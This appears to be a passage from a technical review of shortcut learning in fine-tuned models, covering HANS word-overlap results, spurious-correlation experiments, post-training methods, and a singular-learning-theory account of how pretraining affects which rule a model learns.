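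A model can also score high on HANS because it is generally less likely to answer "entailment". When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram-like summary of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The summaries exaggerated small differences between sentences, which led the model to answer "no entailment" more often, including when that was wrong.

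Overlap may also help prompted models interpret metaphors. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, could draw inferences from metaphorical sentences. Accuracy tended to be lower when premise and hypothesis shared less text, and the paper suggests that high overlap may explain the models' good scores. This evidence is only a correlation, and sentence length may account for some of it. The paper measured overlap by the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, which tends to be larger for longer sentences, and accuracy was also lower on longer sentences.

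### Has the model already seen the test?

HANS and all its labels have been public since 2019, so any model that has since trained on large amounts of web text may have seen them. This would matter a great deal because McCoy and colleagues found that BERT could score 100% on HANS after training on pairs from the same templates and still fail on most long sentence pairs of another kind.

Gao and colleagues used HANS only for the final test, so they could not tune their method to it. However, the pretraining data for Llama or Qwen may have included HANS.

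The scores make complete memorisation unlikely. A model that had memorised HANS and used the memorised answers would score close to 100%, as BERT did, rather than 39% or 82%. Partial exposure to HANS could still have raised the scores, particularly for GPT-4o, whose developer doesn't publish its training data. A better test would use new pairs with the same kinds of grammar but different templates, written after the model finished training. A much lower score on the new pairs than on HANS would suggest that HANS was in the training data.

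Examples in a prompt can also leak information about the test. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a HANS test of a 530-billion-parameter model in which the solved examples in the prompt came from HANS's own training set. Such examples can show the model what a counterexample looks like, so the results aren't comparable with scores from a prompt that only describes the task. This may not always matter much, since Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o had about the same overall accuracy with five examples from the training set as with none.

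### Taking the counterexamples away

A high score doesn't show whether the model needed the counterexamples in its fine-tuning data, even if the model has never seen the test. Tu and colleagues tested this by deleting those examples and comparing the effect with that of deleting examples at random. The HANS scores in the table above were obtained without such a comparison.

The closest thing to one is an experiment by Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* They worked with Llama-2-7B as follows:

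1. Fine-tune the model on some or all of MultiNLI.
2. Fine-tune a second copy to write new pairs in the style of MultiNLI.
3. Train the first model further on real pairs, on generated pairs, or on generated pairs selected so that every entailed pair has full word overlap and no other pair does.

The selected pairs contain no counterexamples to the overlap rule. As the model trained on them, its accuracy on HANS overlap pairs with no entailment dropped towards zero. Training on generated pairs without this selection did not consistently lower this accuracy.

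Selecting examples this way changes the training data more than deleting counterexamples would. Fewer than 2% of the entailed pairs in MultiNLI have full overlap, so a model that relies only on the overlap rule can't do well there, whereas the rule is always right in the selected set. The experiment shows that a pretrained model with seven billion parameters will adopt a perfect shortcut, but it doesn't show how much of the model's earlier success on HANS came from natural counterexamples.

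Zhang and Pavlick also recounted the counterexamples in MultiNLI and found 241 among their 391,722 training pairs. This is close to McCoy and colleagues' count of 261 and far from Tu and colleagues' 727, so the lower count seems more likely to be right for a strict definition of overlap. Counterexamples were about twice as common in the generated pairs, at one in 830 compared with one in 1,600 in MultiNLI, which may partly explain why the generated pairs did so little harm.

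Gao and colleagues built AmbiMath, a set of 200 arithmetic problems with no counterexamples to either of two rules. The answer to each problem is both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2, and neither rule is more natural than the other. The rules disagree on the test problems, so for 17 and 5 the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B didn't settle firmly on either rule, following the first in 65.3% of cases and the second in 34.7%.

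They then tried to settle the matter with a sentence that says which number to use. Putting the sentence in the training prompts hardly helped once the test prompts left it out. Their own method works better. It adds two terms to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss with the right hint − γ × loss with a misleading hint)

The model is trained to give the correct answer after the right hint and trained against giving it after the misleading one. When tested with no hint in the prompt, it then followed the intended rule in at least 96% of problems. On HANS the method helped much less, raising accuracy where the shortcut fails from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen. The person writing the hints also has to know the shortcut, just as someone writing counterexamples would.

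A test by Sun and Troitskii is more worrying because the model could already do the task. Before fine-tuning, the small Qwen2.5-0.5B judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with about 88% accuracy. Sun and Troitskii then fine-tuned it on reviews where a fixed marker appeared at the start of every negative review and no positive ones. When they tested it on reviews where half of each kind had the marker, accuracy fell to 51%. It was 83 points higher when the marker's presence or absence matched the label as in training than when it didn't, which implies roughly 93% and 10%.

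The marker and the wording of the reviews both predicted the labels, though the researchers describe the marker as the only thing fine-tuning could teach the model. The model was already good at interpreting the wording, but fine-tuning still made it rely on the marker. The researchers did not add counterexamples, so we don't know how many would have been needed to prevent this.

### Three methods of post-training

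Post-training is the further training that turns a pretrained language model into a useful assistant. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce a good answer word by word.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.
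- **Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO)** uses single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

They applied each method to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters that had already been post-trained once. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, solving school maths problems and writing text under constraints. They planted nine different shortcuts in the training data, each in either 10% or 90% of the examples, which gave 162 trained models.

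The table shows accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, with the 10% version before each arrow and the 90% version after it. It leaves out two writing tasks on which nearly every model scored close to zero.

| Task and planted shortcut | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right solutions contain certain common words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Maths: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
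| Questions: right answers contain certain words | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Questions: right answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions: the answer is in the last 70% of the passage | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Questions: the right answer is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| Writing: right answers use a vocabulary of three words | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

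DPO and KTO scored far higher than supervised fine-tuning on maths, while supervised fine-tuning scored higher on most of the questions about passages. Shuieh and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the task. However, supervised fine-tuning also had the largest drops on the passage questions, of 12 and 36 points, so its high scores there don't mean that it resisted the shortcut.

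The rows where accuracy hardly changes are weak evidence that models didn't learn the shortcuts. A model could learn to put the word "number" into every solution and still get the sum right. Models also still had to solve the maths problems whose answers fell in a narrow range. In the paper's example, the problem ends with an instruction to divide the result by 20, which brings the answer into the range. Accuracy collapsed only with the "no answer" shortcut, because a model that follows it gets every answerable question wrong.

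DPO may have held up partly because it changed the models less. Supervised fine-tuning used three passes through the data and a learning rate four to seven times higher than those of the other two methods, which used one pass each. The paper gives no scores for the models before this training, so it's hard to say how much each method changed them.

Size did not reliably protect a model either. In the "no answer" test, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 30% to 7% with KTO, while the largest model fell only from 34% to 31%. With supervised fine-tuning, however, the largest model fell further than the others, from 47% to 7%. The researchers call their evidence on size inconclusive. No version of the experiment put the shortcut in every example, so it tests a large change in the shortcut's share but not the removal of every exception.

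### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in eight datasets that test language models for this ability. They asked a language model to propose simple rules, turned each rule into a program and flagged any rule that beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether features such as answer length predicted the correct answer. They found shortcuts in four of the eight datasets. In one of them, Hi-ToM, a single rule about where an object is when a certain character leaves the scene gives the right answer 95% of the time.

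They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM, another dataset that failed, and tested them on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. Besides supervised fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, with and without written reasoning.

| Training | 3B model, ExploreToM | 3B model, Hi-ToM | 7B model, ExploreToM | 7B model, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
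| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Before training, the larger model led by 12.5 points on ExploreToM. After training, the smaller model was slightly ahead with supervised fine-tuning and slightly behind with reinforcement learning. On OpenToM, a dataset that passed the audit, the larger model kept a lead of about six points with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with reasoning. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a simple shortcut takes so little capacity to learn that a larger model has no advantage. But the trained models all scored above 93% on ExploreToM, which also left little room for a larger model to do better.

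On Hi-ToM, all the trained models did worse than before training, and the larger model lost more, between eight and ten points. Reinforcement learning did not prevent the drop, which fits Cruz and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning also favours easily extracted features.

Hi-ToM is a strange choice for this test because it has the most severe shortcut of the datasets the researchers examined. The drop shows that what the models learned from ExploreToM didn't carry over to Hi-ToM, but a higher score wouldn't have proved that the models were reasoning about beliefs. The researchers also compared different datasets rather than ExploreToM with and without its shortcut, so other differences between the datasets may have contributed to the drop.

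### Answering questions about a video without the video

Fine-tuning can create a shortcut even when the training data exclude questions that the pretrained model could already answer by a shortcut. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, started with a large set of multiple-choice questions about short videos. They asked the pretrained model each question three times without the video, removed the questions it got right every time, and fine-tuned it on the remaining 57,000.

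The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new questions from the same source and on Perception Test, which has a different kind of video and question. Both test sets were filtered in the same way as the training data.

| Test | Model | With the video | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | Before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Same source | After fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | Before fine-tuning | 61.1% | 21.3% |
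| Perception Test | After fine-tuning | 61.1% | 38.3% |

On questions from the same source, the model improved greatly and used the video more than before. On Perception Test, its accuracy rose by 17.0 points without the video but did not change with it. Shin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut had displaced some of the model's earlier use of the video.

Some of the 17 points may come from the filter, which removed questions that the original model happened to get right without the video. This made that model's text-only score artificially low, so a model that merely guessed differently would do better on the remaining questions. The rise to nearly 50% on questions from the same source seems too large for the filter to explain. Text-only accuracy also rose in all seven models tested, including one with 32 billion parameters, and was already well above chance after training on 1,000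 questions.

Their remedy blocks certain changes to the weights. They feed the pretrained model questions without videos, record the activity in each layer, and find the directions, the columns of a matrix *U*, that account for 95% of it. During fine-tuning they remove those directions from the update:

allowed update = update × (I − *UU*ᵀ)

The models kept nearly all of the improvement on the original task, and text-only accuracy rose much less. They also improved more on six other benchmarks than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance, but it blocks good uses of the text along with bad ones, at least in the directions it covers.

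### Where the shortcut is stored

Sun and Troitskii's method of discarding part of the fine-tuning update works after training instead. They write the change in each weight matrix as a sum of terms:

fine-tuned weights − original weights = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term maps one direction in the layer's input (*v*) to one direction in its output (*u*), with strength σ. The method keeps the strongest 5% to 20% of the terms and drops the rest.

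The fivefold reduction in the accuracy gap on CivilComments comes from the paper's abstract. The largest reduction the paper lists in detail, with less than two points of accuracy lost, is 68%, or about threefold. Across three models and four datasets, the reductions ranged from 23% to 68%, and the smallest was on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is word overlap.

They suggest that fine-tuning stores broadly useful patterns in the strongest terms and shortcuts in the weaker ones. In support, keeping only the weakest terms ruined accuracy faster than it closed the gap, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. Training with LoRA, which limits the number of terms from the start, didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having fewer terms.

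But it takes 73% to 78% of the terms to account for 90% of the update's total squared strength, so dropping the weakest 80% or more removes a large part of what fine-tuning did. The gap may have shrunk partly because the model moved back towards its original weights, which hadn't learned the shortcut. The researchers say they can't separate the two explanations. They also truncated only some layers. For the smallest model on CivilComments, the later layers seemed to hold much of the shortcut, but for the 7-billion-parameter model no single part of the network did.

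On the marked film reviews, the entire effect came from moving the model back toward its state before fine-tuning. Removing more of the fine-tuning update raised accuracy from 51% to 87%, just short of the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

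## Whether pretraining changes which solution is cheapest

Pretrained models often need fewer counterexamples than models trained from scratch, and a few need none. This would make sense if pretraining made the intended rule easier to learn relative to the shortcut. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights give the same predictions, has a precise measure of that difficulty. But one part of the measure, the complexity of a given solution, doesn't depend on where training started. If pretraining makes the intended rule easier to learn, it usually has to do so without changing that complexity.

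### The cost of a solution

The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. This learner starts with a prior, φ, which says how plausible each setting *w* of the model's weights is before any training, and then updates it on *n* labelled examples. The cost of a region of weights is its free energy:

F = −log ∫ e^(−*n*L(*w*)) φ(*w*) d*w*

L(*w*) is the average loss per example, log is the natural logarithm, and the integral covers the weights in the region. F is low if the region contains many weights that fit the data and aren't too improbable under the prior. Suppose the weights in one region implement the shortcut and those in another implement the intended rule. If F differs by 10 nats between the two regions (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the learner assigns about 22,000 times as much probability to the region with lower F.

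When there are many examples, the cost of the region around a solution *w*\* is roughly

F ≈ *n*L(*w*\*) + λ log *n* + *c*

- *n*L(*w*\*) is the total loss on the training examples.
- λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is.
- *c* covers everything that grows more slowly than log *n*. It includes −log φ(*w*\*), the penalty for a solution that the prior makes implausible.

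In *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, Munn and Wei (2024) give this formula without separating out the prior. They credit the method behind it to Sumio Watanabe (2009).

λ measures how precisely a model's weights must be set to keep its loss low. Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, whose best value is 0. If the loss is *w*², it stays below 0.0001 only while the weight is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is *w*⁴, the weight can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. λ is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴, so with 10,000 examples the complexity penalty is 4.6 nats for *w*² and 2.3 nats for *w*⁴. A rule that needs many precisely set weights has a high λ, while weights that hardly affect the predictions add little to it.

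### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortcut and the intended rule fit the ordinary training examples equally well, but the shortcut loses 2 nats more on each of *k* counterexamples. (It would lose about that much by giving the correct label a probability of 14% while the intended rule gives it nearly 100%.) Suppose also that the intended rule costs C nats more in complexity and prior combined. The intended rule is then cheaper whenever

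2*k* > C

| Model | C | Intended rule is cheaper | Similar finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 1,000 | Above 500 counterexamples | BERT's architecture with random starting weights scored 49.9% on HANS after training on MultiNLI |
| Pretraining | 200 | Above 100 counterexamples | The pretrained BERT scored 62.5% after the same training |
| Much more pretraining | Below 0 | Always | RoBERTa base usually followed a grammatical feature even when the word "the" fitted every training sentence |

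McCoy and colleagues counted 261 counterexamples to the shortcut in MultiNLI. That is enough to make the invented pretrained model switch to another rule, but too few for the invented model with no pretraining. Real models fit this pattern only loosely. BERT, which is pretrained, still got most of the HANS pairs wrong where the shortcut fails, and a model that had switched rules would get them right.

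Now let the model keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues think large models do. If each exception costs 1 nat to store, the shortcut's extra cost falls from 2*k* to *k*, which doubles the number of counterexamples needed. Take the pretrained model with C = 200:

- With 128 counterexamples, the shortcut used to cost 256 nats extra and lose. It now costs 128 and wins.
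- With 261, it costs 261 nats extra and still loses.

A negation rule covers all but 128 of the 261 MultiNLI counterexamples, so the model would only have to store those 128 one by one. If the rule took less than 72 nats, the shortcut, the negation rule and the 128 stored exceptions would together take less than 200, and the shortcut would be preferred on the full set. The number of counterexamples can therefore be misleading if a short second rule covers many of them.

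This example can fit almost any result, because nobody has to choose a value of C in advance. An independent measurement would make it testable. The description lengths that Lovering and colleagues computed come closest to one, since for a Bayesian learner the description length of the labels is exactly F. But their networks weren't Bayesian, and each description length is for a single feature rather than a whole solution.

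### What the starting weights can change

λ describes the shape of the loss surface around one particular setting of the weights. Two networks with the same architecture, task and data have the same loss surface. A given setting of the weights therefore has the same λ whether training began from random weights or from BERT.

Many settings of the weights can implement the same rule. A network could identify a verb's subject compactly or wastefully, for example, and the compact version would have a lower λ. Pretraining may lead fine-tuning to a compact version that training from scratch would never find. Even so, that version was already on the loss surface, and pretraining only helped the network reach it.

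This leaves three ways in which pretraining could make a model more likely to end up with the intended rule.

A Bayesian learner could use a prior centred on the pretrained weights, which would make distant weights less probable. If the intended rule is close to the pretrained weights, this prior penalizes it less. The penalty that Utama and colleagues added for moving away from the pretrained weights has the same form as a Gaussian prior of this kind.

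Such a prior has less influence as the data increase. In this invented example, the intended rule's λ is 30 higher than the shortcut's, which gives it an extra penalty of 300 nats with 22,000 examples and 450 nats with 3.3 million. The last two columns give the number of counterexamples at which neither rule is favored.

| Model | Extra prior cost of the intended rule | C with 22,000 examples | C with 3.3 million | Counterexamples at 22,000 | Counterexamples at 3.3 million |
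|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 700 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 500 | 575 |
| Pretraining | −100 | 200 | 350 | 100 | 175 |
| Much more pretraining | −400 | −100 | 50 | None | 25 |

Without counterexamples, the model with the most pretraining tends to follow the intended rule when it has 22,000 examples, but goes back to the shortcut when it has 3.3 million. If the intended rule had a lower λ than the shortcut, more data would eventually favour the intended rule, whatever the prior.

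The result is different if counterexamples make up a fixed share of the data. At 1%, a dataset of 22,000 examples contains 220 counterexamples, enough for both pretrained models to learn the intended rule but not for the one trained from scratch. A dataset of 3.3 million contains 33,000, and all three models learn the rule. An advantage from the prior should therefore disappear when counterexamples are plentiful. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' results on tinted pictures, where they were plentiful and pretraining hardly helped.

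Pretraining could affect which solution fine-tuning reaches by changing where it starts. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and doesn't compare distant solutions, so it can settle in one valley of the loss surface while a solution with lower loss lies in another. More examples of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the average loss, but they don't remove the ridge between the valleys. An advantage from a good starting point could therefore survive any amount of data. We would also expect otherwise identical training runs to learn different rules if they start near a ridge.

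**Freezing every layer except the last** leaves fine-tuning with far fewer weights to adjust and a different loss surface, so λ and the lowest possible loss can both change. If the frozen features clearly reveal the intended feature, the model benefits however much data it has. If they don't contain it, no number of counterexamples will help, because the total loss of the best available rule keeps growing in proportion to *n*. LoRA restricts the model in a similar way.

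### Two valleys for the same BERT

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for ridges between fine-tuned models. They used the hundred BERTs that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MultiNLI from the same pretrained weights. For each pair of models, A and B, they blended the weights:

blended weights = α × weights of A + (1 − α) × weights of B

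They moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss of each blend on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. If the loss rises in the middle, a ridge of higher loss separates the two models. Sorting the models by the height of these ridges gave two groups.

| | Smaller group (12 models) | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI accuracy | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| HANS overlap pairs where the shortcut fails | 9.6% | 30.1% |

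Loss rose little or not at all along the path between models in the same group, and rose more between models in different groups. So the loss on ordinary data, which contains hardly any counterexamples to the shortcut, was enough to predict how a model would behave when the shortcut fails.

This is hard to explain if training simply finds the solution that best balances fit and complexity. If each run were a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, a split of 88 to 12 would mean that the two valleys differ in log probability by only 2 nats, in a dataset of nearly 393,000 examples. Half a point of accuracy alone corresponds to about 2,000 examples. Complexity could offset that difference, but it would have to do so almost exactly. It seems much more likely that small random differences led the runs to different valleys.

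However, the ridge seems to separate two shortcuts, one more sophisticated than the other, and neither valley contains the intended rule. Models in the larger group tended to do badly on the HANS constituent pairs, which suggests that they relied on a shortcut that requires some grammar. Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller group as unaware of syntax and the larger one as aware of it.

They also followed models during fine-tuning on QQP, the question-matching task. Models near the edge of the shortcut group sometimes moved towards the other group, but those near the centre moved further in, so longer training is unlikely to get them out. The two QQP groups performed similarly on PAWS, with average F-scores of 0.424 and 0.436.

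Some of their other results make the valleys look less like traps:

- Curved paths connect the two MultiNLI groups with almost no rise in loss, so the ridges block only the straight route.
- RoBERTa models, which start from longer pretraining, did better on the overlap pairs and formed no clear groups.
- When the researchers trained BERT's final layer first and then the whole network, the grouping mostly disappeared and the HANS results shifted slightly.

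They think the grouping may be a sign that BERT would have benefited from more pretraining. The RoBERTa result fits this, although RoBERTa's pretraining differed from BERT's in other ways.

All of these models began with pretrained weights, so the experiment can't show what happens without them. For that, Juneja and colleagues cite Neyshabur and colleagues, who found in earlier work on images that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights ended in the same valley. Networks trained from scratch had ridges between them, even when they shared random starting weights. Pretraining apparently narrows the choice of valleys, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are good.

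### Which feature the network learns first

Pretraining may also change which solution a network reaches by changing how quickly it learns each feature. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied this in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update on one example changes a network's output on another. If many training examples push the output in the same direction, the network quickly learns the feature they share.

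The kernel splits the training error into separate components. When the kernel stays constant, which holds for extremely wide networks, each component shrinks at its own rate:

remaining error = initial error × e^(−η*st*)

η is the learning rate, *t* is the training time and *s* is the strength of the component. When a component of strength 1 has shrunk to 1% of its initial size, one of strength 0.1 is still at 63%.

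Lim and colleagues call a feature available if it lines up with the strong components. They prove that in a linear network, features shared by a large group of training examples are generally stronger than those shared by a small group. The shortcut fits most of the training data, so the network learns it first.

The shortcut can also keep its influence once training has finished. In a simple case where the average examples of the different groups are at right angles and have length 1, and every group has the same variance, the final weight on a group's feature is

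weight = group's share of the data ÷ (variance + group's share of the data)

Suppose two groups make up 45% and 5% of the data. With a variance of 0.01, their features get weights of 0.98 and 0.83. With a variance of 1, the weights fall to 0.31 and 0.05, so the common group's feature gets more than six times as much weight as the rare group's. Pretraining would reduce this imbalance if it gave examples of the same kind more similar representations in the network, but the study didn't test that.

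One experiment tested whether pretraining changes availability, using training pictures in which 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the color shortcut was more available than the correct answer both early and late in training, and the model's predictions followed the shortcut. When the same architecture was first pretrained on ImageNet, the correct answer was more available throughout, and the predictions mostly followed it.

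This is direct evidence that pretraining can reverse which of the two features is more available, but the case is very favourable. ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so the network had already learned something close to the intended feature. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut remained more available even in the pretrained ResNet-18. It's not obvious why Waterbirds didn't benefit too, since ImageNet also contains many birds.

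The measurement is also delicate. The researchers defined the shortcut from the network's actual errors, which for this task meant calling everything a dog except dark cats. This shortcut is wrong only for light cats, which make up 2.5% of the training pictures. The researchers measured availability on 500 random pictures, so the comparison probably depends on about a dozen pictures of light cats.

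Availability also doesn't always predict what a network uses. In a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, the background was less available to an unpretrained network than the correct answer, yet the network's test predictions followed the background more closely. The network had first learned to label every picture a landbird, because most of them showed landbirds, and this made the correct answer look more available than the background.

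Pretraining can change the kernel because the kernel depends on the network's current weights. λ is a property of a solution and doesn't depend on how the network reached it. The reversal on cats and dogs shows that pretraining changes what a network learns first, but not that the intended solution became less complex.

### Reusing an old ability

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2024) reports that the easiest way to change a pretrained model is often to reuse a capability it already has. Whether this reduces reliance on spurious heuristics depends on which capabilities the model has.

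They pretrained a small transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. One of its tasks was to count how often a given letter appears. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter "b". In some of the fine-tuning strings, there was always exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

What the model learned depended on how often it had counted "b" during pretraining:

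| Share of counting examples about "b" in pretraining | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 30% or 10% | Learned to count "b" even when 80% of the strings fitted the shortcut |
| 0.1% | Usually did well only on strings that fitted the shortcut |

With just 0.1%, the model could learn the intended rule only if the researchers used the higher of their two learning rates and some of the strings broke the pattern. The models that had counted "b" more often weren't good at it before fine-tuning, but they had enough of the ability for fine-tuning to build on.

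The researchers searched the model that used the shortcut for the neurons whose removal would best restore its ability to count "a". At the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and made the model worse at its new task. A simple classifier could also still read the number of "a"s from the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning had added what the researchers call a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability that was still there.

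Pretraining can reduce the number of nats needed to learn either rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shortcut takes 500 nats from scratch and the intended rule takes 1,500, so C is 1,000. A model that has practised counting "a" might need only 20 nats to learn to add one to the count, while the intended rule still takes 1,400. C rises to 1,380, so the model now needs more than 690 counterexamples instead of 500. Pretraining would have made this model more likely to rely on the shortcut, even though it made both rules easier to learn.

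The researchers found that old abilities also survive fine-tuning in more realistic models. They pretrained language models to write simple stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. After this fine-tuning, one model wrote twists in 12% of its stories. Training it to write twists again raised this to 44% after 30 steps and 81% after 300. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. This experiment had no shortcut, so it supports the claim that abilities persist but not the claim about which rule a model prefers.

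A wrapper is close to the pretrained weights, so it is probable under a prior centred on them and easy for gradient descent to reach. Either could explain why fine-tuning produces one, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations. Jain and colleagues used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, and low rates keep the weights close to where they started. The wrapper was most localised at the lower of the two rates. This suggests the training path matters, because changing the learning rate doesn't change the loss surface.

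### Frozen features

Researchers can calculate the Bayesian cost more directly when most of the network is frozen. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, did this for small classifiers that take their input from a frozen pretrained model. They calculated an approximation to the evidence, which is the probability that the model gives to the correct labels, averaged over the prior:

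evidence = e^(−F)

High evidence therefore means a low cost. Each pretrained model was paired with the classifier that gave the highest evidence, chosen from a range between a linear classifier and one with two hidden layers. This makes the comparison fairer, because some models store information in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

Across 28 tasks, including MultiNLI, random features never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. T5 did best on all four tasks that involved whole sentences or passages. But fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, did better than a multilingual BERT at identifying the tense of words, and it did best on every word-level task in Turkish. The researchers think fastText does well in Turkish because it builds word vectors from smaller pieces, and Turkish words are also made of smaller pieces.

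This is good evidence that pretraining can make a task easier to solve overall when the features are frozen, but it doesn't show which rule the classifier uses. Immer and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which features are spurious, so a model that made word overlap very easy to detect would get a high evidence score on MultiNLI. Their setup may even favour such a model, since they represented each passage by averaging its word vectors. An average probably preserves which words appear better than who did what to whom.

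Comparing the rules would require calculating the evidence for each separately. One way would be to label the same sentences first by the shortcut and then by the intended feature, much as Lovering and colleagues did with description length. The difference between the two values would estimate C for that frozen model.

Even that wouldn't show what full fine-tuning does. On two of the four sentence tasks, BoolQ and RTE, the evidence was little higher for pretrained features than for random ones. The researchers suspect that the classifiers mostly predicted the most common answer regardless of the features.

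### Measuring λ

Munn and Wei wanted to know which of several pretrained networks would be easiest to fine-tune, and proposed choosing the one with the lowest free energy on the new task. They calculate free energy over only the weights within a fixed distance of the pretrained ones. This limit acts as a prior that no amount of data can override, because weights beyond it have zero probability.

The data for the new task often don't exist yet, but under certain conditions, the free energy on the pretraining data provably gives an upper bound on the free energy on the new task. One condition is that the pretraining data must cover everything in the new task. If a network were pretrained only on horses and the new task included only cars, the bound would be infinite.

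They tested this with ResNet-18 networks pretrained on 64 classes of small images and then fine-tuned on other classes. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries over part of each update into the next) all lowered the free energy in pretraining and improved accuracy on the new classes. Across networks, the correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.82 after fine-tuning on all 20 new classes and −0.89 after fine-tuning on only five examples from each of five classes. Two other measures had weaker correlations. Pretraining loss often ended up at a similar value, so it did little to distinguish the networks.

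The experiment did not include a shortcut, so it provides only limited evidence about whether pretraining makes a shortcut or the intended rule easier to learn. A network has low free energy on a new task if many nearby weights fit the training data. If a shortcut fits those data perfectly, weights that implement it count as much as weights that implement the intended rule. A network could therefore be very easy to fine-tune because its pretrained weights are close to weights that implement the shortcut. Munn and Wei also note that they can rigorously connect free energy to accuracy on the new task only when the fine-tuning is Bayesian, which ordinary fine-tuning isn't.

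Intrinsic dimension has a similar limitation. It is the smallest number of directions in which the weights must be free to move from their starting point for the model to do well on a task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) used it to explain why fine-tuning language models works well. Because it is measured from the pretrained weights, pretraining can lower it without changing the λ of any solution. A low value means that the model can reach some good solution by moving its weights in only a few directions, and on ambiguous training data that solution could be the shortcut.

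None of these studies measured λ for both the shortcut and the intended solution, with and without pretraining. Juneja and colleagues came fairly close by measuring sharpness, which is the most the loss can rise within a small distance of a solution. Sharpness poorly predicted which models relied on word overlap. This doesn't rule out a difference in λ, because λ depends on the volume of the low-loss region around a solution, while sharpness depends only on the direction in which the loss rises most.

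The method that Munn and Wei used to estimate free energy could also estimate λ. It takes random steps around a solution, with a pull towards low loss, and averages the loss at the places it visits:

λ ≈ *n* × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution) ÷ log *n*

With invented values of 22,000 examples, a loss of 0.100 at the solution and an average of 0.120 nearby, λ would be about 44.

Warstadt and colleagues' grammatical tasks would suit such a test, because the shortcut and the intended feature agree perfectly in the ambiguous training data. A researcher could train networks of the same design with and without pretraining, adding enough counterexamples to some networks' training data to produce the intended rule, and then estimate λ for every network on the ambiguous data alone. A lower λ for the pretrained network's version of the intended rule would mean that pretraining had led to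 a simpler solution. If λ was about the same with and without pretraining, but only the pretrained network preferred the intended rule, the cause would have to be the prior or the training path. Varying the amount of ambiguous data could help separate these two causes, since a preference that comes from the prior should weaken as the data increase.

The estimates may be too noisy for this, especially in larger models. Munn and Wei say calculating free energy remains difficult for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, and their experiments used small image networks.
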